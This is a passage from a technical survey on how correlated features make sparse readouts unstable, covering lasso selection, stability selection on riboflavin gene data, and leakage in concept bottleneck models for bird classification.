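How far this applies to sparse readouts depends on their features, and the available measurements differ widely among neurons, concept scores and sparse autoencoder latents.

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) grouped the neurons of the language models BERT and XLNet by the correlation of their activations over about 44,000 words. They then kept one randomly chosen neuron per group and trained classifiers on those neurons. They could drop 85% of BERT's 9,984 neurons and 92% of XLNet's without losing average accuracy. Many different sets of neurons can therefore support equally good classifiers, each of which would be explained by a different list of neurons.

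However, the neurons in a group were not necessarily near-copies, because the grouping behind these figures allowed correlations as low as about 0.3. A single pair correlated at 0.3 has a variance inflation factor of only 1.10. Groups could also span several layers, whereas a readout usually takes its features from one. For image networks, Norrenbrock and colleagues note in *QPM* that choosing neurons only for their relation to the classes can select very similar ones, which then move towards the same concept during retraining. Their method penalizes such pairs.

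Concept scores probably correlate more, because the concepts are correlated. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) plots the correlations among 40 human-annotated attributes of celebrity faces and finds two blocks, one associated with men and one with women. Even perfect scores for these attributes would have the same correlations. Many concept bottleneck models get their scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) reports that CLIP scores for related concepts rise together in groups. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) gives an average similarity of 0.69 between CLIP's directions for different concepts. Similar directions don't always produce correlated scores, because the component they share may hardly vary from image to image.

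The figures for sparse autoencoder latents are much lower. *MetaSAEs* (2026) measured how often latents are active together, across about 209 million pairs. The median correlation was −0.0005 and the highest was about 0.13. Even the highest would barely affect the weights if it involved only a single pair. But most of these pairs are unrelated, and a readout for one label tends to select related latents. Many readouts also combine a latent's activity over a whole text, which gives related latents more chances to appear together. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) predicts that latents with similar labels will occur in the same documents, and found that some pairs do so because they respond to the same or neighbouring words.

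Pairwise correlations can also miss a dependence among three or more features, like the one between age, education and experience in the wage survey. None of these studies reports eigenvalues or variance inflation factors for the features of a fitted sparse readout, although both are easy to compute when a class uses only 20 features. Sparse models can still include strongly correlated features. In the earlier glass study, lasso models with only three, four, five or seven features included two with a correlation of 0.99. The sum of such a pair's standardised weights is usually much more reliable than either weight alone, so it is safer to report the pair as one reason.

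## Gene selection with the lasso: which correlated feature is kept

Two nearly identical features can be reported as one reason only if the readout keeps both. A lasso often keeps one and gives the other a weight of zero, so a reader can't tell from the weights that there was an alternative. By 2005, researchers had noticed that the genes selected in this kind of analysis varied between samples of patients.

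Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, studied the problem in *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium that makes riboflavin (vitamin B2). Their data contain the riboflavin production rate and the activity of 4,088 genes for 115 samples. The aim is to find the genes that affect production so that engineers can breed a more productive strain.

Nobody knows which genes are relevant in these data, so Meinshausen and Bühlmann made a version in which most were certainly irrelevant. They picked six genes at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples. When they chose the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, the model included 14 shuffled genes. No penalty separated the six unshuffled genes from the rest. Three of them stood out, but any model that included all six also included many shuffled genes.

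Selection is harder in real data, where one gene can be a near-copy of another. The shuffling broke the correlations between the six real genes and the rest, so no shuffled gene could be a near-copy of a real one.

### Why the lasso drops one of two near-copies

The L1 penalty does not fully determine how two identical features share their weight. If the best total is 0.4, weights of 0.4 and 0 give the same predictions and the same penalty as 0.2 and 0.2. Weights of 0.6 and −0.2 also give the same predictions, but their penalty is twice as large. The same-sign split that the user sees therefore depends on the software. When started from zero, the algorithm that Friedman and colleagues describe gives all the weight to whichever feature comes first in the data file.

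With near-copies there is usually a single best answer, but tiny differences determine it. Take two standardised features with a correlation of 0.99, and let the stronger one have a correlation of 0.50 with the label. At λ = 0.1, the lasso gives that feature a weight of 0.50 − 0.1 = 0.40 if it is the only one in the model. The second feature enters only if its covariance with the remaining error exceeds λ:

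R₂ − 0.99 × 0.40 > 0.1, or R₂ > 0.496

A gap of 0.004 between the two correlations is thus enough to remove the second feature. If the two correlations are exactly equal in a sample of 115 and we refit on random halves of it, the gap varies with a standard deviation of about 0.012 (for normally distributed data). The lasso then drops one of the two features in about 73% of the halves, so each feature is kept in about 64%.

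With a million examples, the sampling error in the gap would be only about 0.0001, and nearly every refit would keep the same feature. This noise should therefore affect readouts fitted to large image datasets much less. But a reader would still see a substantial weight on one feature and zero on the other, although the two predict almost equally well.

### Counting selections over random halves

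Stability selection turns this variation into a measurement. For the riboflavin data, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the samples.
2. Fit the lasso at a range of penalties and record which genes get non-zero weights at each.
3. Repeat this about 100 times, and calculate how often the lasso selects each gene at each penalty.
4. Keep the genes whose highest selection frequency reaches a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

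On the partly shuffled data, the first four genes to stand out were all real ones.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also prove a limit on the expected number of false selections, E(V):

E(V) ≤ q² / [(2π − 1) p]

Here p is the number of features, π is the threshold, and q is the average number of features that the lasso selects on one half of the data over the whole range of penalties. The proof assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. An irrelevant feature is then selected on one half with probability at most q/p, and on both halves of a random split with probability at most (q/p)². A feature with a selection frequency of π must be selected on both halves in at least a fraction 2π − 1 of the splits. By Markov's inequality, an irrelevant feature reaches the threshold with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1), and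 there are at most p irrelevant features.

With 4,088 genes and a q of 57, the limit is about one false gene at a threshold of 0.9 and about four at a threshold of 0.6.

The assumption of equal chances fails when an irrelevant gene is a near-copy of a relevant one, because the lasso is much more likely to select the near-copy than a random gene. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledged that real data may violate the assumption, so they tested the limit on real gene measurements with simulated responses. Stability selection made far fewer false selections than the cross-validated lasso and found almost as many of the true genes. Because the correlations among the genes were real, the limit seems to hold under some violation of the assumption.

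Later analyses of riboflavin data only partly agree. *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024) reports the first two results in the table. The third comes from *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) and the fourth from *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025). The numbers in brackets are selection frequencies.

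| Method | Genes selected |
|---|---|
| Stability selection with the lasso (2014) | LYSC, YOAB, YXLD |
| Ridge regression adapted to resist outliers (2021) | 41 genes, including those three |
| Stability selection with the lasso (2024) | YXLD (0.61), YOAB (0.56), LYSC (0.54), YCKE (0.53) |
| The same after reducing the correlations among genes (2025) | YXLD (0.95), LYSC (0.81) |

Two genes appear in every list. But the selection frequencies in the 2024 study are close together, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would leave only YXLD. The study also measured how similar the selected sets were across subsamples, and the score never passed 0.75, the cutoff it uses for a stable result. It concludes that stability selection is unstable on these data. Reducing the correlations between genes before selection raised the score to 0.75, which suggests that correlated genes had caused much of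 the instability.

### An irrelevant feature that more data does not remove

Noise is not the only reason that the lasso selects wrong features. Zhao and Yu showed in 2006 that it can find the right set only if the features meet what they called the irrepresentable condition. (*Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) credits Zou and Meinshausen and Bühlmann with the same result.) To check the condition for an irrelevant feature, regress it on the relevant features. Reverse the sign of each coefficient whose relevant feature has a negative true weight, and add up the results. The absolute value of the sum must be below 1:

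|sign(β_S)ᵀ (X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹ X_Sᵀx_k| < 1

X_S contains the relevant features, β_S their true weights, and x_k the irrelevant feature.

Suppose the label is y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent with variance 1. A third standardised feature, x₃, has no effect of its own but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other two. In a bird classifier, x₁ and x₂ might be scores for "webbed feet" and "flat bill", and x₃ a score for "lake". Regressing x₃ on x₁ and x₂ gives each a coefficient of 0.6. The coefficients sum to 1.2, so the condition fails.

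Suppose the lasso used only the two true causes. The penalty would shrink each weight from 1 to 1 − λ, leaving an error of λx₁ + λx₂. The covariance of x₃ with this error is 0.6λ + 0.6λ = 1.2λ. This is greater than λ, so the lasso wrongly selects x₃ too, however small the penalty. The table gives the lasso weights for unlimited, noiseless data.

| λ | Weight of x₁ | Weight of x₂ | Weight of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
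| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At penalties between 0.7 and 1.2, the irrelevant feature is the only one in the model.

The condition depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as the correlations. If the label were x₁ − x₂, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso would leave x₃ out. *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) explains that the lasso tends to select many irrelevant features because the condition becomes restrictive when the number of features is large.

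Even when the lasso is wrong about which weights are exactly zero, its weights can still be nearly right. In the table, the weight of x₃ shrinks towards zero as λ does, and *Lasso-type recovery* proves more generally that lasso weights can converge to the true ones even when the condition fails. *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) therefore suggests using the lasso as a first filter, then a second selection step. At λ = 0.1, a second step that removed weights below 0.1 would select the right features.

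Plain stability selection would not remove x₃, because the lasso selects it on nearly every half of a large dataset, giving it a selection frequency close to 1. To fix this, Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso also multiplies each feature's penalty by a random factor in every refit. Suppose the factor is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and λ is small. Then x₃ enters when 0.6 times the sum of the factors for x₁ and x₂ exceeds its own factor, which happens in five of the eight combinations. The two causes, x₁ and x₂, are always selected, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps them and removes x₃. Meinshausen and Bühlmann found the same pattern in a simulation with 200 samples and 200 features. On the partly shuffled riboflavin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six real genes above every shuffled one.

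### Sparsity and stable predictions

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012), in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*, prove that a sparse learning algorithm cannot have a different kind of stability, called uniform stability. Uniform stability measures how much removing one training example can change the error on any possible test example, in the worst case over all training sets. The upper bound on this change shrinks in proportion to 1/m for ridge regression, where m is the number of training examples, but need not shrink for the lasso.

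*Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), by the same researchers, gives a short proof for the lasso, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose two features are identical in every training example except one, where the first feature is 0, the second is 10, and the label is 0. The other examples require a total weight of 3. If all the weight is on the first feature, the readout correctly predicts 0 for the exception. Without that example, the two features are identical throughout the data, so a refit could equally well put all the weight on the second feature. The new readout would then predict 30 for the removed example. Adding more ordinary examples doesn't help, because the two features are identical in those too.

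The theorem concerns prediction errors, and its proof depends on an exact tie and an unlucky choice between the tied solutions. It doesn't establish how often the lasso will select different features on ordinary data. When two near-copies of a feature always agree, one can replace the other and change the explanation without affecting the predictions.

### One ranking for models that disagree

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider three desirable properties of explanations that rank features by importance. A ranking is faithful if it places feature A above feature B whenever A is more important to the model, stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce, and complete if it orders every pair of features.

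They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for any two features A and B in a correlated group, some model gives more importance to A and another gives more to B. A complete ranking must place one above the other. If it places A above B and is stable, it does the same for the model that gives B more importance, so it is not faithful to that model. The same argument applies if it places B above A.

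The proof doesn't use correlation or accuracy, but correlation matters because it makes equally accurate models likely to disagree. Caraker and colleagues show that such disagreement must occur when two features are perfectly symmetric, meaning that swapping them doesn't change the data distribution. Swapping their weights in a linear readout then gives another readout with the same accuracy and the opposite order for the two features.

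Real features are rarely that symmetric, and high correlation alone does not make their order unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, Caraker and colleagues found three correlated pairs of features, none with an unstable order. In tumour measurements, two features with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of comparisons between models. The paper's subtitle gives "Under Collinearity" as the only condition under which no ranking can have the three properties, but the features must also be similarly important.

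Caraker and colleagues state that, for the lasso, the importance of the kept feature divided by that of a dropped one is infinite at any positive correlation between them. This is true whenever the lasso drops a feature, because the dropped feature's importance is zero. But they assume that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from every correlated group, and they report no lasso experiments. The assumption is false at moderate correlations. In the earlier example with λ = 0.1, if the features had a correlation of 0.5 instead of 0.99, the lasso would also keep the second feature whenever its correlation with the label exceeded 0.30.

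A computer check of the paper's proofs confirms only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions. The main theorem assumes only that some models disagree. The formula for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, needs further axioms about how often the trees use each feature and how this relates to importance. For one-split trees and a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.26 between the dominant feature and the others, but the measured ratio was 1.99. The guarantee about how fast averaging many models removes the instability requires all the axioms.

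#### The survey of 77 datasets

Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public datasets to see how common unstable rankings are. For each dataset, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different random seeds and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 appeared in their less common order in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

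A dataset counts toward the 68% if it has even one unstable pair, so the survey doesn't show that most of a typical ranking is unreliable. Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can easily miss a pair that is only slightly unstable. But a mostly stable pair can also be counted as unstable. By their calculation, this has a 7.5% chance of happening to a pair whose less common order has a true rate of 5%. If a dataset had 30 such independent pairs, the chance of counting at least one would be about 90%.

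The figure also does not apply to sparse readouts. The trees differed because each seed used different random subsets of rows and features. A lasso fitted twice to the same data with the same software gives the same weights, so its instability comes from changes in the data or the features.

### What each remedy gives up

The elastic net can keep both near-copies, but only if its squared penalty is large enough. In the example with a correlation of 0.99 and λ = 0.1, a pure lasso drops the second feature when the gap is above 0.004. With α = 0.99, the default in Wong and Santurkar's released code, this limit rises only to 0.0044. With α = 0.5 it is 0.026, and both features would be kept in about 97% of the random halves. But the list also gets longer and can include more irrelevant features. If x₃ had a correlation of only 0.3 with each of the two causes, the lasso would leave it out, but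 an elastic net with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1 would include it.

Stability selection reduces false selections but misses some relevant features. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) tested it on the riboflavin data with boosting in place of the lasso. Standard stability selection gave the sparsest models, but variants that chose the feature set by its prediction error predicted better. Stability selection can also miss features that are near-copies, because selections are divided between them. In the earlier example, each has a selection frequency of about 64%, so a threshold of 90% would remove both, even though one of them is needed in every half of the data.

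Counting selections by group solves this problem. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that one can count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a set, which would be 100% of the time for this pair. One can then say that the pair matters, but not which member does. Someone also has to decide which features belong together, and a correlation cut-off of 0.9 may give different groups from one of 0.8.

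Another remedy is to report the range of weights among all models that predict almost equally well. If two features have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and 0.50 with the label, the best unpenalised weights are about 0.25 each. Moving all the weight to one feature raises the error by only about 0.13% of the label's variance. An analyst who accepts that extra error would report that each weight can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. The analyst must also report that the two weights add up to about 0.5, since a reader might otherwise think that both could be zero. The width of the ranges depends on how much extra error the analyst accepts.

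Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging each feature's importance over many models and reporting a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In their simulations, averaging 25 models reduced how often features within a correlated group changed order from 16–19% to 3–4%. The order of the two tumour measurements stabilised more slowly, and still changed in 29.8% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. The paper reports no changes with averages of 50 models, but there were only 50 models in total, so these averages were probably all the same.

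An averaged ranking describes the training procedure and may be wrong about the one model in use. An organisation could avoid this problem by using the average of several linear readouts as its model. This average is itself a linear readout, with a score equal to the average of their scores, so its weights explain it exactly. But it would contain every feature that any of the original readouts selected, so it would no longer be very sparse.

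### Whether instability makes one explanation false

An explanation of one model can still be correct even if another model would have a different one. Caraker and colleagues accept that an unstable ranking "is not wrong", because it reflects the specific model, but they add that other researchers may be unable to replicate it.

The reply holds for the readout itself. If one readout uses gene A and another uses its near-copy B, the explanation of each is correct, and their outputs will differ on any sample where A and B differ.

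The choice of model can similarly change the reason a rejected loan applicant is given. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43.2% of 6,602 rejected applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 similar models the lender used. Each reason would have been correct for the model that produced it, but a lender could still influence, to some extent, which reasons its applicants receive by choosing among the models.

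The reply fails when the explanation is meant to be about something other than the readout. If a biologist modified gene A rather than gene B because of the weights, a readout fit to a different half of the samples might have favored B. The same problem arises when researchers fit a sparse readout to learn how a deep network makes its decisions. If two readouts match the network's outputs equally well but use different neurons, the match gives no reason to prefer either set of neurons. When the features change with the random seed, as sparse autoencoder latents can, researchers must also work out which features correspond before they can compare the sets.

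## Bird classification with annotated concepts: scores that carry hidden class information

Features that people name in advance don't need to be matched between models, because "black wing" is supposed to mean the same thing in all of them. Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) predict labels from scores for such features, usually with a linear layer. If each score contains only information about its named concept, the layer's weights show which concepts count for or against each label. Much of the research on CBMs concerns how the scores carry other information as well.

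### The bird task and three ways to train the model

Concept bottleneck models are usually tested on CUB, the dataset of bird photographs on which Norrenbrock and colleagues tried their five-feature models. It has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, annotated for 312 attributes such as bill shape and leg colour. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020), which introduced the method, used 112 of these attributes. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon et al., 2026) surveyed 123 papers on such models and found that 72 used CUB.

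A CBM has a detector, which is a deep network that gives each concept a score between 0 and 1, and a head, which turns the scores into a species. There are three ways to train them:

- Independent training fits the detector to the annotated concepts and fits the head to the same annotations. The head sees no predicted scores until someone uses the model.
- Sequential training fits the detector first and then fits the head to the detector's scores.
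- Joint training fits both at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the detector depart from the annotations when that helps to identify the species.

A person can also correct a score, which researchers call a concept intervention. If the detector misses a bird's black wings, the person sets "black wing" to 1 and the head recomputes the species. If accuracy rises as a person corrects more concepts, researchers take this as evidence that the head uses the concepts as an expert would.

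### At most 200 concept vectors

Annotations of individual photographs are noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same 112 concept values. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) note in *CBM-Bench* that a concept therefore counts as present even when a branch hides that part of the bird. With independent training, the head trains on at most 200 different concept vectors, one per species.

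Many weight matrices classify 200 such vectors perfectly. One choice uses, for each species, a weight of 1 for every concept it has, −1 for every concept it lacks, and a bias of minus the number of concepts it has. A bird's score for a species is then minus the number of concepts on which the two disagree. If no two species share a vector, a bird scores 0 for its own species and at most −1 for any other. Changing every weight by up to 0.004 leaves all 200 answers correct, because it narrows this gap by at most 2 × 112 × 0.004 ≈ 0.9.

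Very different matrices may also work. Eight yes-or-no concepts can distinguish up to 256 species, so a head might need only a small part of the list. The penalty and the training algorithm determine which matrix is learned, because scaling up any of these matrices brings the usual training loss arbitrarily close to zero. The annotations therefore allow many different weights on "black wing", even if the detector makes no errors.

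Annotating concepts by species also makes interventions look more effective than they would be in practice. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained five CBMs jointly on CUB. The heads classified 70.7% of photographs correctly from the detectors' scores and 99.5% from the annotated concepts. But those 112 annotated values nearly identify the species, and anyone who takes them from the species table must already know the species. Skirzyński's group instead used annotations of individual photographs, with all 312 attributes and only 25 species. Correcting every concept raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%.

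### How a score for "black wing" can identify a species

Suppose that species A and B both have black wings, and that the detector can't tell them apart by any other concept. It gives "black wing" a score of 0.91 for every A and 0.97 for every B, perhaps because B's plumage is glossier. Both scores mean yes. But a head that sees them during training can learn a "black wing" weight that is 100 higher for B than for A, with an intercept that is 94 lower. B's score minus A's score is then

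100 × 0.91 − 94 = −3 for a bird of species A

100 × 0.97 − 94 = 3 for a bird of species B

The head predicts the right species with a probability of about 0.95 in both cases. Someone reading the weights would conclude that black wings are strong evidence for B over A, but both species have black wings, and the weight actually reflects gloss.

Correcting the score by hand now causes a misclassification. If a person confirms that a bird of species A has black wings and sets the score to 1, the difference becomes 100 − 94 = 6, and the head classifies the bird as species B with a probability above 0.99.

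This is an example of leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) traces the finding to two papers from 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that affect a score, and found that an accurate concept detector may still rely on parts of the image that don't show the concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when concepts are continuous scores, the head can use information in those scores about other concepts or the label.

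Havasi and colleagues (2022) proposed hard concepts as a remedy. A hard model rounds each score to yes or no before passing it to the head, whereas a soft model passes on the score itself. Rounding turns 0.91 and 0.97 into the same number, so the head can no longer separate A from B, and the weight on "black wing" can no longer reflect gloss. This makes the weights easier to interpret but lowers accuracy. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, because a score of 0.55 for a blurred wing becomes the same "yes" as a score of 0.99 for a clear one.

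### Measuring leakage

CBM-Bench, a set of tests for these models, uses a measure called concept-to-label leakage, from Parisini and colleagues (2025). For concept i it is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the annotated value and y the label. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity gives about another, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the label. With the example's two equally common species, H(y) is 1 bit. The annotation is "yes" for both species, so it gives 0 bits about the label, while the score gives 1 bit, so the leakage is 1. Researchers average the leakage over all concepts.

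Leakage between concepts is similar. For each pair of concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues take the mutual information between the two predicted scores and subtract the mutual information between the two annotations, then average the result over all pairs. If the "black wing" score rises slightly whenever the bird has a red eye, it carries information about the eye that the black-wing annotations do not.

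These measures compare only how much information the scores carry. A "black wing" score that detected red eyes instead could carry exactly as much information about the species as a correct one, and its concept-to-label leakage would be zero. The measure also favours hard models by construction. A yes-or-no value carries at most 1 bit, and naming one of 200 equally common species takes 7.6 bits, so the leakage of a hard concept on CUB can't exceed 0.13. A small average leakage can also add up across concepts. If 112 scores each leaked 0.01 and no two leaked the same information, together they would be enough to identify the species.

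One of Skirzyński's results shows that a low value can be misleading. The table gives both measures for four kinds of model trained on pictures of cartoon robots.

| Model | Concept-to-label leakage | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| CEM (a list of numbers for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| ProbCBM (a probability distribution for each concept) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
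| ECBM (scores how well image, concepts and label fit together) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

ECBM has almost no leakage because, unless someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Its concept scores therefore do not explain its decisions.

### Hard and soft models compared

Alshami and colleagues tested three hard and three soft models on CUB and on two datasets with annotated object parts. All six used ResNet-50 as their image network. The table shows the percentage of images each model classified correctly, with an ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison.

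| Dataset | Concepts | Classes | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | 200 | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
| PartImageNet | 40 | 158 | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 20 | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |

The PartImageNet row is the clearest evidence of leakage in any of these studies. Its concepts are coarse, such as "quadruped head" and "fish tail", and many classes share them. A classifier that Alshami and colleagues trained on the true yes-or-no values got only about 12% of images right. The soft models detected 98–99% of the concepts correctly, yet they classified over 70% of images correctly. Nearly 60 points of that accuracy must come from differences between scores that stand for the same yes-or-no value. A large weight on "quadruped head" in one of these models therefore mostly reflects information that the concept's name doesn't describe.

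On CUB, the hard models are about as accurate as the soft ones, so a designer could round the scores with almost no loss of accuracy. This is partly because CUB's annotations are almost enough to identify the species on their own.

Alshami and colleagues also removed concepts one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured the area under the resulting accuracy curve. On CUB it was 0.07–0.09 for the hard models, 0.10 for the standard soft CBM, and 0.47 for CEM, which spreads its evidence over many concepts. The soft CBM's result doesn't fit their conclusion that hard models rely on a small set of concepts and soft models on a wider one. Removing a concept also removes whatever its score leaks, so this test can't show whether a model uses the black-wings score for black wings or for the gloss it leaks.

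Alshami and colleagues found that the measures are broadly correlated. Hard models leak less, and their scores match single annotated concepts more distinctly. They also plot the correlations between measures separately for hard and soft models on each dataset, with one point per model. Each correlation therefore uses only three points, too few to show, for example, that better localisation reduces leakage.

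### Adding the missing bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how people train these models. The architecture forces all information through the numbers behind the concept scores. Training optimizes each number to predict its concept but doesn't penalize any other information it contains. In the worst case, a number could encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the training objective.

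They propose the Minimal CBM, which adds the missing penalty. For each yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the number before the logistic function towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else is in the image. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to this number. Scores of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to 2.3 and 3.5 before the logistic function. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise obscures the remaining difference. Even with the full gap of 1.2, the noisy number would identify the right species only 72% of the time.

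If the penalty works, it protects the interpretation of the weights as rounding does. CBM-Bench includes this model, and the results suggest that the penalty did not work at the strength Alshami and colleagues used. On PartImageNet, the Minimal CBM classified 72% of images correctly, six times what the true concepts allow, so much other information still reached the head. On CUB, it had the highest species accuracy of the six models, 74%, but only 72% of its concept predictions were correct, compared with 95–96% for the others. A stronger penalty might keep the other information out, but a model that used only the 40 concepts would fall to roughly 12% accuracy on PartImageNet, so no method can preserve both the accuracy and the meaning of the weights there.

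### Whether "black wing" detects black wings

Rounding and penalties can't remove class information that is already in the annotations. Since every photograph of a species has the same 112 values, a detector can get them all right by recognising the species and outputting its usual attributes. Its "black wing" score would then indicate that the bird looks like a species with black wings. Concept-to-label leakage would be zero, because the annotations carry the same information about the species as the scores do.

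SUB, a benchmark by Bader and colleagues (2025), tests for this with synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute of the species is replaced by another. In CBM-Bench, the six models detected the new attribute in 28–34% of the pictures, which is worse than guessing yes or no at random. They still reported the attribute that had been replaced in 39–50%. The hard models did no better than the soft ones. Alshami and colleagues think this suggests that the models memorise each species' list of concepts. The models may have failed partly because the pictures are synthetic and the detectors were trained only on photographs, but a detector that relied on the wing's appearance should still do better than chance.

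Evidence about which parts of the image the detectors use is less clear. Alshami and colleagues measured how much of each concept's attribution falls inside the annotated region. For CUB, the average was 26–40% with Grad-CAM and 53–68% with Guided Grad-CAM. A third attribution method's ranking of the six models had almost no correlation with the ranking from either (−0.03). The low figures are consistent with the detectors using more of the bird than the named part, but they vary too much between methods to show how much more.

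### Giving one model's head another model's detector

If a detector and its head have developed a private code, the head should fail when it receives another detector's scores. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested for such a code by training several models with the same list of concepts, then pairing each head with the other models' detectors.

On CUB, average accuracy fell from 70.7% to 70.2%. The researchers also shuffled which concept went to which input of the head, and accuracy dropped to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. The heads therefore depend on which concept each input represents, and the concept scores have roughly the same meaning across heads.

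All these models were trained with full weight on the concept error (λ = 1). To test the effect of less supervision, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used synthetic pictures of coloured shapes with ten concepts and five classes. The table shows the results, in per cent, for joint training with a single head.

| λ | Own detector | Another detector | Correct concepts | Head given true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
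| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 | 33.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 | 23.3 |

With λ at 0.01, the model still classifies almost every picture correctly, but its concept predictions are right only about half the time, so the weights labelled "red" and "circle" don't refer to those concepts. Training each detector with five heads at once, so that it could not adapt to just one, raised the swapped accuracy at λ = 0.1 from 26.1% to 48.6%, which is still too low for a reader to trust the names.

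Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because two detectors with the same architecture and training data may leak in the same way. If both gave A 0.91 and B 0.97, their heads would be interchangeable, but both "black wing" weights would still be weights on gloss. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe a similar case, in which "wings" always appear against a blue background and every detector can learn to use the background. The CUB heads' 99.5% accuracy on the annotated concepts is some evidence against this problem, since a head that relied on gloss would get birds like A wrong when "black wing" is exactly 1. But the test compares accuracies, not weights, so the weights of two interchangeable heads could still explain the same decision differently.

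A single explanation can also change with the detector. For one photograph of a groove-billed ani, which the model misclassified as a shiny cowbird, the five detectors agreed on the bird's black plumage but gave "grey legs" scores of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. With the same head weights, grey legs would contribute almost nothing for two detectors and close to the maximum for two others.

### Correcting concepts when the true rule is known

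Nobody knows the correct weights for CUB, so Skirzyński and colleagues drew cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A known rule determines each robot's type from body features such as foot shape. The researchers trained the head of their standard CBM on the true concept values, as in independent training.

Having knees counts against one type in the true rule, and a head trained on true values can learn this. But the detector's accuracy on knees was at chance because they were not visible in the small images. On a real picture, the contribution of "has knees" is therefore a meaningful weight multiplied by an uninformative score. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced this weight to zero, the model became more accurate on its own scores. Correcting every concept then improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the original model. So the original weight was true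 to the data and useful to an expert who could check the knees, but it mostly added noise when applied to the detector's scores.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested for leakage by replacing a score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. In an ordinary intervention, a person replaces the score with the true value. Rounding keeps the model's answer the same, so any loss of accuracy must come from discarding the other information in the score. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots where they intervened, using the concepts in the true rule.

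| Model | Own answers | True values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 |
| CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 |
| ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 |
| ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 |

The standard CBM does not change, as expected for a head built for yes-or-no values. The others lose 11 to 16 points. Some of this loss may come from removing information about uncertainty rather than leaked class information, because the test uses robots for which an uncertain concept could change the answer. Supplying the true values still improves CEM by 18 points. A model can leak a lot and still respond well to corrections, so success under intervention does not show that the scores are free of leakage.

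### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga uses this observation to argue that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because experts can't annotate everything in advance. Nobody can recognise reptiles reliably from a list that omits scales, for example. A model that uses only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate, and people will not use it.

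On this account, leakage is benign if the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out about the label and is separate from the part of the model that changes when a person corrects a concept. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error when every concept has its true value. Independent training is the extreme case, where the head learns only from true concept values.

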